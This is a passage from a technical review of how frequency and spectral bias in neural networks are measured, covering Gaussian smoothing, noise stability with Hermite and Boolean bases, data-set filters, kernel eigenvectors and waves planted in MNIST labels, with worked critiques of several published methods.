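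Smoothing makes a steep test classifier less steep. With s = 100, its steepest slope is 25 and its output rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over a distance of 0.044. After smoothing with σ = 0.1, the steepest slope is about 3.9 and the same rise happens over a distance of 0.26. A classifier with s = 1 hardly changes. In both cases the predicted labels stay the same, because the smoothed output still crosses one half at w·x = 0. However, smoothing can move a curved boundary, and it can remove a pocket of one class that is much narrower than the noise.

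*DAVE* (2026) uses noise in this way to find which parts of an image a vision transformer relied on. It averages a component of the network's gradient over Gaussian perturbations to remove high-frequency artefacts. Xu and colleagues apply a Gaussian filter to the labels across a data set instead of to the classifier.

### How much the output changes

The difference between the clean and noisy outputs measures the high frequencies. Shifting the input by σz multiplies each wave by exp(iσ k·z), so each wave in the difference has the factor exp(iσ k·z) − 1. The squared size of this factor is 2 − 2 cos(σ k·z), and the cosine again averages to exp(−σ²|k|²/2). Parseval's theorem then gives

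∫ E|f(x + σz) − f(x)|² dx = (2π)⁻ᵈ ∫ 2(1 − exp(−σ²|k|²/2)) |f̂(k)|² dk

The mean squared change is therefore a weighted sum of the *energy* |f̂(k)|² at each frequency. The weight is zero at k = 0 and approaches 2 for frequencies well above 1/σ. For the test wave, the average squared change is 1 − exp(−σ²κ²/2). At σ = 0.1 this is 0.39 for κ = 10 but almost exactly 1 for both κ = 50 and κ = 500, so noise of this size barely distinguishes the two higher frequencies.

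For very small noise, the weight is close to σ²|k|². Dividing by σ² and letting σ shrink to zero leaves the squared gradient:

∫ |∇f(x)|² dx = (2π)⁻ᵈ ∫ |k|² |f̂(k)|² dk

The average squared gradient is thus a moment of the spectrum, the energy weighted by squared frequency. Measuring it takes little compute, since one backward pass through a network gives the gradient at an image. The test wave has an average squared gradient of κ²/2 and an average squared value of 1/2, so the square root of their ratio is κ.

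When there are several waves, the moment combines their frequencies. Suppose a wave with κ = 10 has a smaller wave added to it, with κ = 1,000 and one hundredth of the amplitude. Both contribute equally to the average squared gradient, and the estimated frequency is about 14, which doesn't match either wave.

For the test classifier, the squared gradient integrated across the boundary is s/6, which grows without limit as the boundary steepens. The label jumps at the boundary, so its squared gradient has no finite integral. With noise of a finite size, the label's squared change still has a finite integral, σ√(2/π), or 0.08 at σ = 0.1. This is proportional to σ, whereas the squared change of a smooth function is proportional to σ² when the noise is small. Halving the noise therefore helps to distinguish a jump, where the squared change falls by half, from a smooth slope, where it falls by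 three quarters.

### Sweeping the noise level

Repeating the measurement at many noise levels gives more information. Let W(q) be the energy at squared frequency q = |k|², added up over all directions, with the factor (2π)⁻ᵈ included. The agreement between the clean and smoothed outputs is then

∫ f(x) f_σ(x) dx = ∫ W(q) exp(−σ²q/2) dq

This is the Laplace transform of W, evaluated at σ²/2. A perfectly measured curve would determine W, but inverting a Laplace transform greatly magnifies small errors because different sums of decaying exponentials can be nearly identical.

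For example, one function might have half its energy at q = 80 and half at q = 120, or frequencies of 8.9 and 11.0. Another might have a quarter at q = 72, half at q = 100 and a quarter at q = 128. If each has a total energy of one, both curves fall from 1 to 0 and never differ by more than about 0.0002. Detecting the difference would take more than ten million pairs of classifier runs. A sweep can easily distinguish a function with most of its energy near κ = 10 from one with most of it near κ = 50, but it cannot resolve much finer detail.

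It also gives no information about direction, because the exponential depends only on the length of k. A wave along the checkerboard pattern and a wave along overall brightness produce identical curves if they have the same κ, although the first responds to the highest image frequency and the second to the lowest. Noise that is stronger in some directions than others would distinguish them. If the noise has covariance matrix Σ, the factor becomes exp(−k·Σk/2).

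### Noise around training images

These integrals weight all points in input space equally, but researchers usually add noise to images from a data set. The smoothed output at each image is still f_σ(x), but averages over the images no longer separate the contributions of different waves.

*Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020) derives the average squared gradient as a sum over frequencies. Each frequency contributes the product of its coefficient and a weighted blend of the coefficients at other frequencies, instead of its own energy. The Fourier transform of the data's density sets the weights. If the data are spread evenly over a wide region, the blend is narrow and the earlier formula is nearly right. But a finite data set consists of isolated points, so the weights do not shrink to zero at high frequencies. A function can have zero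 gradient at every training image and still oscillate rapidly between them.

Camuto and colleagues were studying noise as a training method. Adding noise to training inputs is an old way to reduce overfitting, and Christopher Bishop had shown in 1995 that it acts like a penalty on the function. With the squared error ½(y − f(x))² as the loss, small input noise adds on average

½σ²|∇f(x)|²

plus a term that involves the function's curvature and terms of higher order. Camuto and colleagues extended the analysis to noise in the hidden layers, where each layer adds a similar penalty on the gradient with respect to its own activations. By the chain rule, the slope of a late layer appears in more of these penalties than the slope of an early one, so the pressure towards low frequencies is greatest near the output.

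In six-layer networks on CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty was larger than all the remaining terms combined in each of 250 random initialisations, and it stayed larger over the first 100 training steps. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, networks trained with the explicit penalty had a similar test loss throughout training to networks trained with real noise. Camuto and colleagues measured the spectrum only in one dimension, on a sum of sine waves like the ones Rahaman and colleagues used, and found that networks trained with noise learned functions with less high-frequency content. The claim that noise has this effect in image classifiers therefore depends on the gradient formula, which blends frequencies.

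The small-noise approximation can also fail badly for a confident classifier. With the cross-entropy loss, the penalty for the test classifier is ½σ²s²p(1 − p), where p is its output probability. For s = 100, σ = 0.1 and a correctly classified image 0.2 from the boundary, the formula gives a penalty of about one ten-millionth. But the noise moves the image across the boundary 2.3% of the time, and the actual increase in average loss is about 0.09.

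Training on noisy inputs can also prevent a network from learning the right function. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that transformers generally fail to recover a random function of a few bits when the input bits contain random errors. The function that best predicts the output from noisy bits tends to be less sensitive than the true function, and transformers are also biased toward less sensitive functions.

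### Gaussian inputs and Hermite polynomials

The formulas become simple again if the inputs themselves follow a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each variable. Waves of different frequencies are correlated under this distribution, but Hermite polynomials are not. The first four, scaled to have an average square of one, are

1, x, (x² − 1)/√2, (x³ − 3x)/√6

For d variables, one multiplies together a polynomial in each variable to get a product h_α(x), where α = (α₁, …, α_d) lists the degrees and |α| is the total degree. Any function f whose square has a finite average is a sum of these products with coefficients f̃(α), and the squares of the coefficients add up to that average. O'Donnell's textbook (2021) covers this expansion and the corresponding one for bits.

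Plain noise would widen the distribution of inputs, so the noisy copy shrinks the original slightly first:

Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Z

Here Z is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between X and Y. Averaging the second-degree polynomial over Z gives (ρ²x² + 1 − ρ² − 1)/√2, which is ρ² times the original polynomial. The same pattern holds at every degree. As *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) sets out, the noise multiplies the coefficient of degree s by ρˢ. The *noise stability* of f, the average product of its values at an input and at the noisy copy, is therefore

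Stab_ρ(f) = E[f(X) f(Y)] = Σ ρ^|α| f̃(α)²

Degree has taken the place of frequency, but the two are not the same quantity. The energy of the test wave at each even degree n is

exp(−κ²) κ²ⁿ / n!

with none at odd degrees. These numbers peak near n = κ². A wave with κ = 10 consists mostly of polynomials with degrees between 80 and 120, and a wave with κ = 50 of polynomials with degrees around 2,500. Setting ρ = 0.995 adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the stability of the κ = 10 wave is then 61% of its average square, the same fraction as before.

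A linear logit has degree one, no matter how steep it is. The test classifier's label, written as −1 or +1, has 64% of its energy at degree one, 11% at degree three, and 14% at degrees of 15 or more.

The permanent of an n by n matrix is at the opposite extreme. It is the polynomial you get from the determinant by changing every minus sign to a plus. Each term multiplies n different entries, so all its energy is at degree n and noise multiplies its stability by ρⁿ. *Gaussian Noise Sensitivity and BosonSampling* (2014) describes it as very noise-sensitive for this reason.

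### Functions of bits

The same theory applies to inputs made of random bits, written as −1 and +1. Each basis function is the product of the bits in one subset S of the variables. Flipping each bit with probability η weakens the coefficients in exactly the same way as the filter that Belis and colleagues describe. *Influence as soft sparsity* (2026) writes the factor multiplying each coefficient as ρ^|S|, where |S| is the order of the coefficient and ρ = 1 − 2η.

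| | All of input space | Gaussian inputs | Random bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copy of x | x + σz | ρx + √(1 − ρ²) z | each bit flips with probability (1 − ρ)/2 |
| Basis | waves | Hermite polynomials | products of bits |
| Role of frequency | length κ of the vector k | total degree n | number n of bits in the product |
| Effect of averaging over noise | factor exp(−σ²κ²/2) | factor ρⁿ | factor ρⁿ |
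| Small-noise measure | average squared gradient | average squared gradient | average sensitivity |

The two right-hand columns often agree numerically. *Noise stability of functions with low influences* proves an invariance principle, which carries results from bits to Gaussian inputs when a function is a polynomial in which no single variable matters much. For example, a majority vote over many bits has nearly the same stability as the test classifier's label under Gaussian inputs.

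For a function whose outputs are also −1 or +1, one can count how often noise changes the output. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives

NS_η(f) = ½ − ½ Σ (1 − 2η)^|S| f̂(S)²

and shows that products of 1/η or more bits hold at most 2.3 times NS_η(f) of the energy. Flipping 1% of the bits changes a majority vote over many bits about 6.4% of the time, so products of 100 or more bits hold at most 15% of its energy. The true figure is about 5%. The same noise changes the parity of 784 bits almost exactly half the time, which leaves the output unrelated to the original.

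*Average sensitivity* considers one bit at a time. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, define it as the average over inputs x of

¼ Σᵢ |f(x) − f(x with bit i flipped)|²

If f is always −1 or +1, average sensitivity is the average number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. For n bits, it is n for parity, about √n for majority, 1 for a function that returns the first bit, and 1/n for the mean of the bits. It equals Σ |S| f̂(S)², which is also the slope of the stability curve at ρ = 1. It is therefore the counterpart of the average squared gradient, and *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) calls it a discrete analogue of smoothness.

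### Noise stability in transformers

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, argue that noise stability is a better measure of simplicity than average sensitivity. They define it with Gaussian inputs, exactly as above, and use it to limit how much energy a function can have at high degrees. Suppose that

Stab_ρ(f) ≥ (1 − δ) E[f(X)²]

Then for any ε between δ and 1, degrees of T or more hold at most a share ε of the energy, provided that

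T ≥ log(1 − δ/ε) / log ρ

To prove this, one splits the sum for the stability at degree T. The terms below T contribute at most their full energy, and the terms from T upwards at most ρᵀ times theirs. The share of energy from T upwards can therefore be at most δ/(1 − ρᵀ), and setting this equal to ε gives the condition on T. (The main text of the paper inverts the base of the logarithm, which would make T negative, but the proof in the appendix is correct.)

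Average sensitivity gives a simpler limit. For a function with an average square of one, the share of Fourier weight at degree T or higher is at most the average sensitivity divided by T. A majority vote over 784 bits has an average sensitivity of about 22, so at T = 15 the limit is 150%, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 100%. For the same function and T, stability at ρ = 0.92 gives a limit of 36%, and the true share is about 14%.

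Haris and colleagues compute both limits for four language models, with inputs of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) and T = 15. They describe the figures as percentages of the total.

| Model | Limit from noise stability | Limit from average sensitivity | Second limit divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.19 | 9.5 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 6 |
| Gemma | 0.0157 | 0.043 | 2.7 |
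| BERT | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2 |

Stability gives the smaller of the two limits in every case. Haris and colleagues call it the more accurate estimate, but the table has no measured share to compare the limits with, so it shows only that the stability limit is tighter. The theory behind the limits also assumes Gaussian or uniformly random inputs, and text does not follow either distribution.

Their other argument against average sensitivity is weaker. By Friedgut's theorem, a function with low average sensitivity is close to one that depends on few variables. Haris and colleagues calculate that the theorem allows up to 1,024 tokens to have a tenth of the total influence each, while they find only 5 to 10. But at most ten tokens can have a tenth each, and the inputs have only 256 tokens. The influence is still notably concentrated, since a handful of tokens has at least half of it.

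Stability is harder to track through many layers. *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions* (2025) proves that it decays exponentially with depth for certain hierarchical functions, though other nonlinear functions of any even depth return their first input and lose no stability. Haris and colleagues derive an approximate rule for transformers that predicts stability will remain above some positive value, but in their simulations it fell to zero whenever the attention layers shrank their inputs.

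Stability has also been used as a training target, by rewarding a network for giving similar outputs on an input and on a copy with some tokens replaced at random. With this reward, a network learning addition modulo 113 began to generalize after about 3,300 steps instead of 4,500, and a small language model reached 70% accuracy in 1,000 steps instead of 4,000. These experiments were very small, and the language model had only 1,000 training examples.

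Without this reward, the stability of a transformer learning the parity of two or three hidden bits fell during training towards the low value of the parity function itself, and it began to fall before the validation loss did. Araya, Datres and Kutyniok (2025), in *Random Spiking Neural Networks Are Stable and Spectrally Simple*, found the opposite trend on images. They trained three-layer spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through all-or-nothing pulses, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They then made 100 noisy copies of each test image, flipping each input value with a probability of up to 1/√d, or about 3.6% for MNIST. Trained networks changed their predictions much less often than random ones on MNIST, and somewhat less often on CIFAR-10, where training accuracy was only 84%. The trend probably differs from parity because a digit usually keeps its label when a few pixels change, while flipping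 any one of the hidden bits reverses their parity. Araya and colleagues prove a limit on high-order energy for random networks, but the proof assumes uniformly random inputs, so their measurements around test images do not give a similar limit for trained networks.

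## Frequency measured on a data set

Araya and colleagues had to run their networks on a hundred noisy copies of each test image. Other methods use only the images in a data set and a network's outputs on them. These methods can also be applied to the labels, which exist only for those images, so researchers can compare a network with its target at each frequency during training.

### Averaging labels over neighbouring images

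Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether networks learn low function frequencies first on real images. Ideally they would have cut the spectrum at some frequency and followed the error on each side of the cut. Instead they used a Gaussian low-pass filter, which requires only averaging. Each training image xᵢ has a label yᵢ, a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The low-frequency part of the label is

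yᵢ(low) = Σⱼ yⱼ G(xᵢ − xⱼ) / Σⱼ G(xᵢ − xⱼ), with G(x) = exp(−|x|²/(2δ))

where j runs over all n training images, including xᵢ itself, and δ is the variance of the Gaussian. The high-frequency part is the remainder, yᵢ − yᵢ(low). Suppose the images near a certain handwritten 4, itself included, are eight 4s and two 9s of about equal weight. The low part of its label is then 0.8 for "4" and 0.2 for "9", and the high part is 0.2 and −0.2.

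Xu and colleagues split the network's outputs hᵢ in the same way and compute two relative errors:

e_low = (Σ |yᵢ(low) − hᵢ(low)|² / Σ |yᵢ(low)|²)^½

and e_high, which has the same form with the high parts. If e_low is below e_high during training for different values of δ, they conclude that the network learns low frequencies first. Otherwise they count the principle as falsified.

They trained three networks from random weights. On MNIST they used a fully connected tanh network with hidden layers of 400 and 200 neurons and squared error loss. On CIFAR-10 they used a small network with two convolutional layers and VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, both with cross-entropy loss. They tested a wide range of δ, and e_low fell much faster than e_high in every case. The filter acts on the outputs, not the loss, so it works with both cross-entropy and squared error.

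### If all images were equally far apart

Gaussian noise surrounds an image with new inputs at every distance the noise reaches. The filter of Xu and colleagues can average only over images that exist, and in thousands of dimensions those are mostly far apart. An extreme case shows what this does. Suppose that all n images lie at the same distance D from each other, and write a = exp(−D²/(2δ)) for the weight of every image other than xᵢ. The filter then gives

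yᵢ(low) = ȳ + λ(yᵢ − ȳ), with λ = (1 − a) / (1 + (n − 1)a)

where ȳ is the average label of the whole data set. For small δ, λ is close to 1 and the low part is the image's own label. For large δ, λ is close to 0 and the low part is ȳ for every image. The change happens where the other images together weigh as much as the image itself, so (n − 1)a = 1. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this gives

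δ = D² / (2 log 49,999) ≈ D²/21.6

The change is fairly abrupt, with λ falling from 0.9 to 0.1 as δ grows from D²/26 to D²/17. In between, the filter only mixes each label with the overall average and does not average over any neighbourhood.

The same λ applies to any function on the images, so the filter does not separate fast waves from slow ones. Apart from its average over the images, a test wave with κ = 10 shrinks by the same factor as one with κ = 1,000, and a steep test classifier by the same factor as a gentle one. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two typical images are roughly 20 apart, and the filter halves the κ = 10 wave at a variance of about 18. A true Gaussian average with that variance, taken over the whole space of images, would multiply the same wave by less than 10⁻³⁸⁰. For a wave to keep 61% of its amplitude under the true average, its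 wavelength would have to be 1.35 D, longer than the typical distance between two images.

The test also becomes too easy to pass. At equal distances, e_high does not depend on δ and is just the size of the network's error around its own average, relative to the spread of the labels. A network that outputs 0.1 for each of ten equally common classes, whatever the image, has an e_high of 1 and an e_low of 0.83 where λ = 0.5 and 0.29 where λ = 0.1. For any network whose average output matches the average label, e_low is below e_high at every δ. A network that ends in a softmax, the usual conversion to probabilities, often starts with nearly equal probabilities and could pass before training begins. This result isn't wrong, because a constant is the lowest frequency, but it does not show the order of the other frequencies and would be the same if the labels were random.

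Real images are not equally far apart, so the results of Xu and colleagues probably reflect more than the overall average. On MNIST, the nearest image shows the same digit about 97% of the time, so the filtered label contains information about which digits similar images show. A fast fall in e_low then means that the network learns what an image has in common with its neighbours before it learns the exceptions. On CIFAR-10, the nearest image in pixel distance belongs to the same class only a little more than a third of the time, so it is less clear what the low part represents. Repeating the experiment with shuffled labels would show how much of the gap between e_low and e_high comes from the overall average. "Frequency" in these experiments is best read as disagreement with nearby training images, where δ determines which images count as near.

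*Phase-shifted Adversarial Training* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applied the filter to CIFAR-10 with δ fixed at 3 and found that e_high falls more slowly under adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples. The paper then added extra output layers to the network, each multiplied by a wave of a chosen frequency, and e_high fell faster.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an image at a typical distance of 20 has a weight below 10⁻²⁷ at δ = 3, and a neighbour has to be within about 3.7 to get a tenth of the image's own weight. The low part of almost every label is then nearly identical to the label itself. The high part is a weighted sum of the differences yᵢ − yⱼ, so it is noticeable only when an image has an unusually close neighbour of another class, and a small number of such pairs could determine e_high. Kim and colleagues may therefore be measuring the error on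 those pairs when they report high-frequency error. The improvement in robustness does not depend on this interpretation. With their method, a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, withstood a standard set of attacks on 52.1% of images, against 51.1% for the best of the other methods.

### A single number for spectral bias

The filtering method leaves open which δ to use, so results for different data sets are hard to compare. Kiessling and Thor (2022), in *A Computable Definition of the Spectral Bias*, let the target function set the cutoff. They start from the variance of the network's error divided by the variance of the target f, and split this fraction into a low-frequency part E_low and a high-frequency part E_high. The spectral bias is

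SB = (E_high − E_low) / (E_high + E_low)

SB is 0 if the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the remaining error are equal, and close to 1 if nearly all of that error is at high frequencies. An SB of 0.8 means that 90% of the error is high-frequency.

To connect the spectrum with the data, they weight the function by the square root of the data's probability density p:

f_p(x) = √p(x) (f(x) − average of f)

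By Parseval's theorem, the energy of f_p then adds up to the variance of f over the data. Half of that energy lies below the cutoff frequency ω₀ and half above it. For one-dimensional inputs with a standard normal distribution, the test classifier's label has a cutoff of about 1.3. For a test wave with κ = 10, the weighting by √p spreads the spike slightly into a peak around 10, and the cutoff at 10 splits that peak in half. The low and high parts then belong to the same wave, so SB has no useful meaning. This definition of the cutoff suits targets with a broad spectrum.

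Kiessling and Thor give two ways to calculate SB. The first is an ordinary DFT, which needs samples on a regular grid. The second works on scattered data. It replaces the Gaussian filter by one with a sharp cutoff. A filter that keeps exactly the frequencies whose entries all lie between −ω₀ and ω₀ corresponds to averaging with a product of functions sin(ω₀x)/(πx), one for each input variable. Squaring the filtered function and estimating the integrals from N data points gives a double sum for the low-frequency energy:

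(1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢ gⱼ / √(p(xᵢ) p(xⱼ)) × (ω₀/π)ᵈ × Πₖ sinc(ω₀(xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ))

Here gᵢ is the value of f at xᵢ minus the average, k runs over the d input variables, and sinc(z) = sin(z)/z. One first solves for the ω₀ that makes this expression equal to half the variance, then replaces f with the network's error to get E_low. E_high is the rest of the error.

The cutoff applies to each entry of the frequency separately, so whether a wave counts as low-frequency depends on its direction as well as on κ. On MNIST-sized images, a wave with κ = 10 that depends on a single pixel has one nonzero entry, equal to 10. A wave with the same κ that follows overall brightness has 784 entries of about 0.36, so it counts as a much lower frequency.

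Most of the experiments used functions of one variable. The main target was exp(−x²/2) Si(100x), where Si(x) is the integral of sin(t)/t from 0 to x. This target is a smooth bump with a very sharp rise in the middle, and its spectrum is broad. Kiessling and Thor trained a five-layer ReLU network on 4,096 points drawn from a normal distribution. SB was about 0.7 throughout training, so about 85% of the remaining error was high-frequency. The DFT on a grid of 16,384 points and the double sum on another 4,096 random points gave almost identical curves.

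They also compared networks of 1,024 neurons arranged in one, two, four or eight layers. The deeper networks had a higher SB but a smaller overall error, and they fitted high frequencies better in absolute terms. A network that is good at high frequencies may therefore still have a high SB, because it is even better at low ones.

No experiment had more than two input variables. In the one with two, a network learned to predict a pixel's colour from its position in a photograph, and SB rose above 0.8 after about 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The function being learned is the image itself, so function frequency and image frequency are the same here. Kiessling and Thor used the DFT for this experiment, so they tested the double sum, which is meant for high dimensions, only in one dimension.

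### The double sum in 784 dimensions

Kiessling and Thor point out that the computation needed for the double sum grows as dN², which is only linear in the dimension d. The 60,000 training images of MNIST give 1.8 billion pairs with 784 factors each, which a modern graphics card can handle. They say a weakness of the method is that it requires the density p. In one dimension they estimated p by placing a small Gaussian on each data point, and SB was barely different from its value with the true density. On MNIST, dozens of pixels near the border are black in every training image, so the data have no density in the full 784-dimensional space. Even without those pixels, the density would be very hard to estimate.

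A more basic problem remains even if the density is known exactly. Let the inputs be spread uniformly over the unit cube, so p = 1 everywhere. When i = j, every sinc factor is 1. When i and j are different images, the product of 784 factors near the relevant cutoff is typically below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Only the terms with i = j matter, and they add up to the variance of f times (ω₀/π)ᵈ/N. Setting this to half the variance gives

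ω₀ = π (N/2)^(1/d) ≈ 3.18

for MNIST's N and d, whatever f is. The same factor then makes E_low exactly half of the network's error, so SB is 0 for every network and every target. To get a meaningful answer, the number of images would have to grow exponentially with the number of pixels, as in the counting argument by Hong and colleagues. The computation stays affordable in high dimensions, but its result no longer depends on the function.

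Later work using the definition has also been in one dimension. Kammonen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Spectral Bias and Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, trained networks of 1,024 cosine units on the same kind of target. SB stayed close to 1 with stochastic gradient descent, but came close to 0 with an algorithm that samples the units' frequencies at random and keeps the useful ones.

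They also trained both kinds of network on MNIST, but there they measured accuracy on noisy images instead of SB. The networks trained by sampling kept their accuracy better with noise on 50 random pixels, but did worse with noise on all 784 pixels. Showing a link between SB and robustness would require measuring both on the same task.

### Eigenfunctions in place of waves

The weights G(xᵢ − xⱼ) form a kernel matrix, with one row and one column for each image. Multiplying this matrix by a list of outputs, one per image, averages each output with those of neighbouring images. The matrix's eigenvectors are the lists that this averaging only rescales, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. Eigenvectors that vary smoothly across neighbouring images have large eigenvalues, and those that change sign between close neighbours have small ones.

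Suppose there are four images in two close pairs, with a weight of 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between pairs. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues are:

| Value on the four images | Eigenvalue | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.1 | overall average |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1.7 | difference between the pairs |
| 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0.1 | difference within the first pair |
| 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0.1 | difference within the second pair |

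If the points are evenly spaced around a circle, the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix are the waves of the DFT. Hong and colleagues therefore define frequency through the eigenfunctions of an averaging operator. These are ordinary Fourier waves for Gaussian averaging over a repeating cube, and the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix for a data set. There are as many eigenvectors as images, so this definition avoids the exponential number of waves that cannot be told apart using the data set.

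Rahaman and colleagues had used this idea in 2018 to explain an odd dip in the validation loss of networks trained on MNIST labels with added waves. They took images of two digits, computed the eigenvectors vₙ of a Gaussian kernel matrix, and sorted them by decreasing eigenvalue. The "spectrum" of a function f is then the list of numbers

f̃[n] = Σᵢ f(xᵢ) vₙ(xᵢ)

with n in place of frequency. To the true labels they added noise in which the coefficient of vₙ was proportional to (n/N)², where N is the number of images. This puts about 97% of the noise energy in the upper half of the list. They trained a six-layer ReLU network on the noisy labels and followed its coefficients.

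Around iteration 200, the network's spectrum matched that of the true labels, and its loss on those labels was lowest. The network then fitted the high-index noise, so its loss on the noisy labels kept falling while its loss on the true labels rose. This explains the dip in validation loss well. But the validation set was the training images with their true labels, so the later rise shows that the network memorised the noise and does not measure its errors on new images.

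Rahaman and colleagues took the DFT of the eigenvectors for 50 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 and found that an eigenvector's index matches its frequency. This is only weak evidence that the index behaves like frequency in 784 dimensions. If all n images were equally far apart, the constant eigenvector would have the eigenvalue 1 + (n − 1)a, where a is the kernel value for any two different images. All the other eigenvectors would share the eigenvalue 1 − a, so their order would be arbitrary. The usefulness of the index on MNIST therefore depends on how unequal the distances between digits are.

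Hong and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,000 images and compared two activation functions, ReLU and a "hat" function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. With the hat, the error along every eigenvector had converged by iteration 200, while the ReLU network converged much more slowly at high indices. The method can therefore detect the absence of spectral bias, which is an advantage over a test that a constant output can pass.

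Their explanation comes from a one-dimensional model in which only the output weights of n neurons are trained. Gradient descent then reduces each part of the error at a rate proportional to an eigenvalue of a matrix built from the activation functions. For ReLU, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest grows as n⁴, which is on the order of 10⁸ for 100 neurons, and the parts of the error that shrink slowly are those that oscillate rapidly. For suitably scaled hat functions, the ratio stays bounded.

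### What the index measures on photographs

The eigenvectors in a basis made from the data are orthogonal on the images, so the squared training error is exactly the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients. A laptop can compute all the eigenvectors for a few thousand images in seconds. But the coefficients describe the network only at those images, and an eigenvector's index has no unit. Adding images or changing the kernel's width changes the eigenvectors, so the hundredth coefficient on one data set has no counterpart on another.

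The eigenfunctions have simple formulas only for special distributions. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (Yu, Yang and Townsend, 2022) explains that for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of Fourier waves on a sphere. To keep these formulas for uneven data, Yu and colleagues weight each training point so that the weighted loss approximates an average over the whole sphere. A natural weight for a random point is proportional to 1/p(x), which again requires the density. For handwritten digits, they made a frequency-weighted loss practical by compressing each image with an encoder-decoder network.

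Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, found an approximate formula for real photographs. First find the principal directions of the data, the perpendicular directions along which the images vary most, second most and so on, and let γᵢ be the variance along direction i. The eigenfunctions are then close to products of Hermite polynomials, one for each direction, with degrees α₁, …, α_d. The eigenvalue is approximately

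λ_α = c_|α| γ₁^α₁ γ₂^α₂ ⋯ γ_d^α_d

where |α| is the total degree and the constant c_|α| depends on the kernel. Karkada and colleagues prove this for Gaussian data in two limiting cases and present it as a falsifiable approximation for everything else. It matched the computed eigenvalues and eigenfunctions closely on SVHN, ImageNet and CIFAR-5m, a set of millions of synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. They could also predict how the test error of kernel regression falls as the training set grows. Fully connected networks learned the polynomials of CIFAR-5m in the order that the formula predicts, even though these networks, unlike a kernel method, change their internal features during training.

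The formula shows how much the index differs from function frequency. For a Gaussian kernel of width σ, each factor γᵢ becomes γᵢ/σ², up to a constant factor. Suppose this ratio is 0.1 for the leading direction and 0.0001 for the checkerboard direction, along which photographs hardly vary. A straight line in the checkerboard direction then has the same eigenvalue as a fourth-degree polynomial in the leading direction, and a cubic in the leading direction counts as a "lower frequency" than the straight line. Two test classifiers with the same steepness, one along each direction, have function-frequency spectra of the same shape. But the linear part of the checkerboard classifier has an eigenvalue a thousand times smaller than the linear part of the other, so gradient descent on this kernel model would take a thousand times as long to learn it.

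The leading directions of photographs are mostly smooth patterns of light and dark, so the index mixes function frequency with image frequency. This mixing makes the index a better predictor of what a network learns first, because the variance of the data affects learning, but it also makes "low frequencies first" harder to interpret. A network may learn a coefficient late because the function oscillates or because the images barely differ in the relevant direction.

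### Newer definitions and weaker claims

Work from 2025 and 2026 still defines frequency through an operator. *A Unified Frequency Principle for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning* (2026) divides the loss into low and high parts according to the eigenvalues of any chosen positive operator. If the operator measures curvature over the whole input space (the negative Laplacian), this division is the sharp cutoff that Xu and colleagues had wanted. *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) studies Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn their activation functions. It measures the severity of spectral bias without a cutoff, by how far apart the eigenvalues for low and high frequencies are.

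Recent theoretical work is also more careful about the order in which models learn frequencies. *Is the Frequency Principle always valid?* (2025) analyses inputs on a sphere and derives conditions under which some higher-degree harmonics are learned no more slowly than lower ones. *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes* (2026) proves a result about very high frequencies only. If the model has made some progress at a given frequency after a given number of steps, then it has made less progress, relative to the initial error, at every frequency above some higher threshold. The theorem does not give the order in which a model learns two moderate frequencies. Nor does little progress at a frequency mean that more training would help, since the model may already be close to the best fit it can reach there.

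## Planting a wave of known frequency in the training labels

Researchers can add a wave to the training labels, train a network on the altered labels, and see whether it learns the wave and how long that takes. Because they choose the wave themselves, they know its frequency exactly, which they don't for an eigenvector. Each image's label changes by an amount calculated from the image's pixels. This is sometimes called noise injection, although the change is not random and the images stay the same.

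### A radial wave on two digits

Rahaman and colleagues introduced the method on MNIST. They took images of two digits, with labels τ₀(x) of 0 and 1, and trained a network on the target

τ_k(x) = τ₀(x) + β sin(k|x|)

where |x| is the *norm* of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. This is a radial wave, whose crests are spheres around the all-black image. The network had six layers of 256 ReLU neurons and trained with squared error. The validation loss came from separate images with their true labels, so it shows how well the network has learned the digits and how much the wave has misled it.

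In one set of runs, Rahaman and colleagues fixed the frequency k at 0.1 or 1 and varied the amplitude β. In another, they fixed β at 0.5 or 1 and varied k. A larger amplitude raised the validation loss when the wave had a low frequency. With a high-frequency wave, the loss dipped early in training and then rose, and its lowest point hardly depended on β. The dip became more pronounced as k increased.

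Their explanation is that the network learns the digits first and the fast wave later, so for a while its output contains almost none of the wave. Once it has completely learned a wave of several cycles, its error on the true labels is about β²/2. For β = 1 that is 0.5, twice the error of a network that outputs one half for every image. A slow wave raises the error from the start of training, so there is no earlier period when the error is low.

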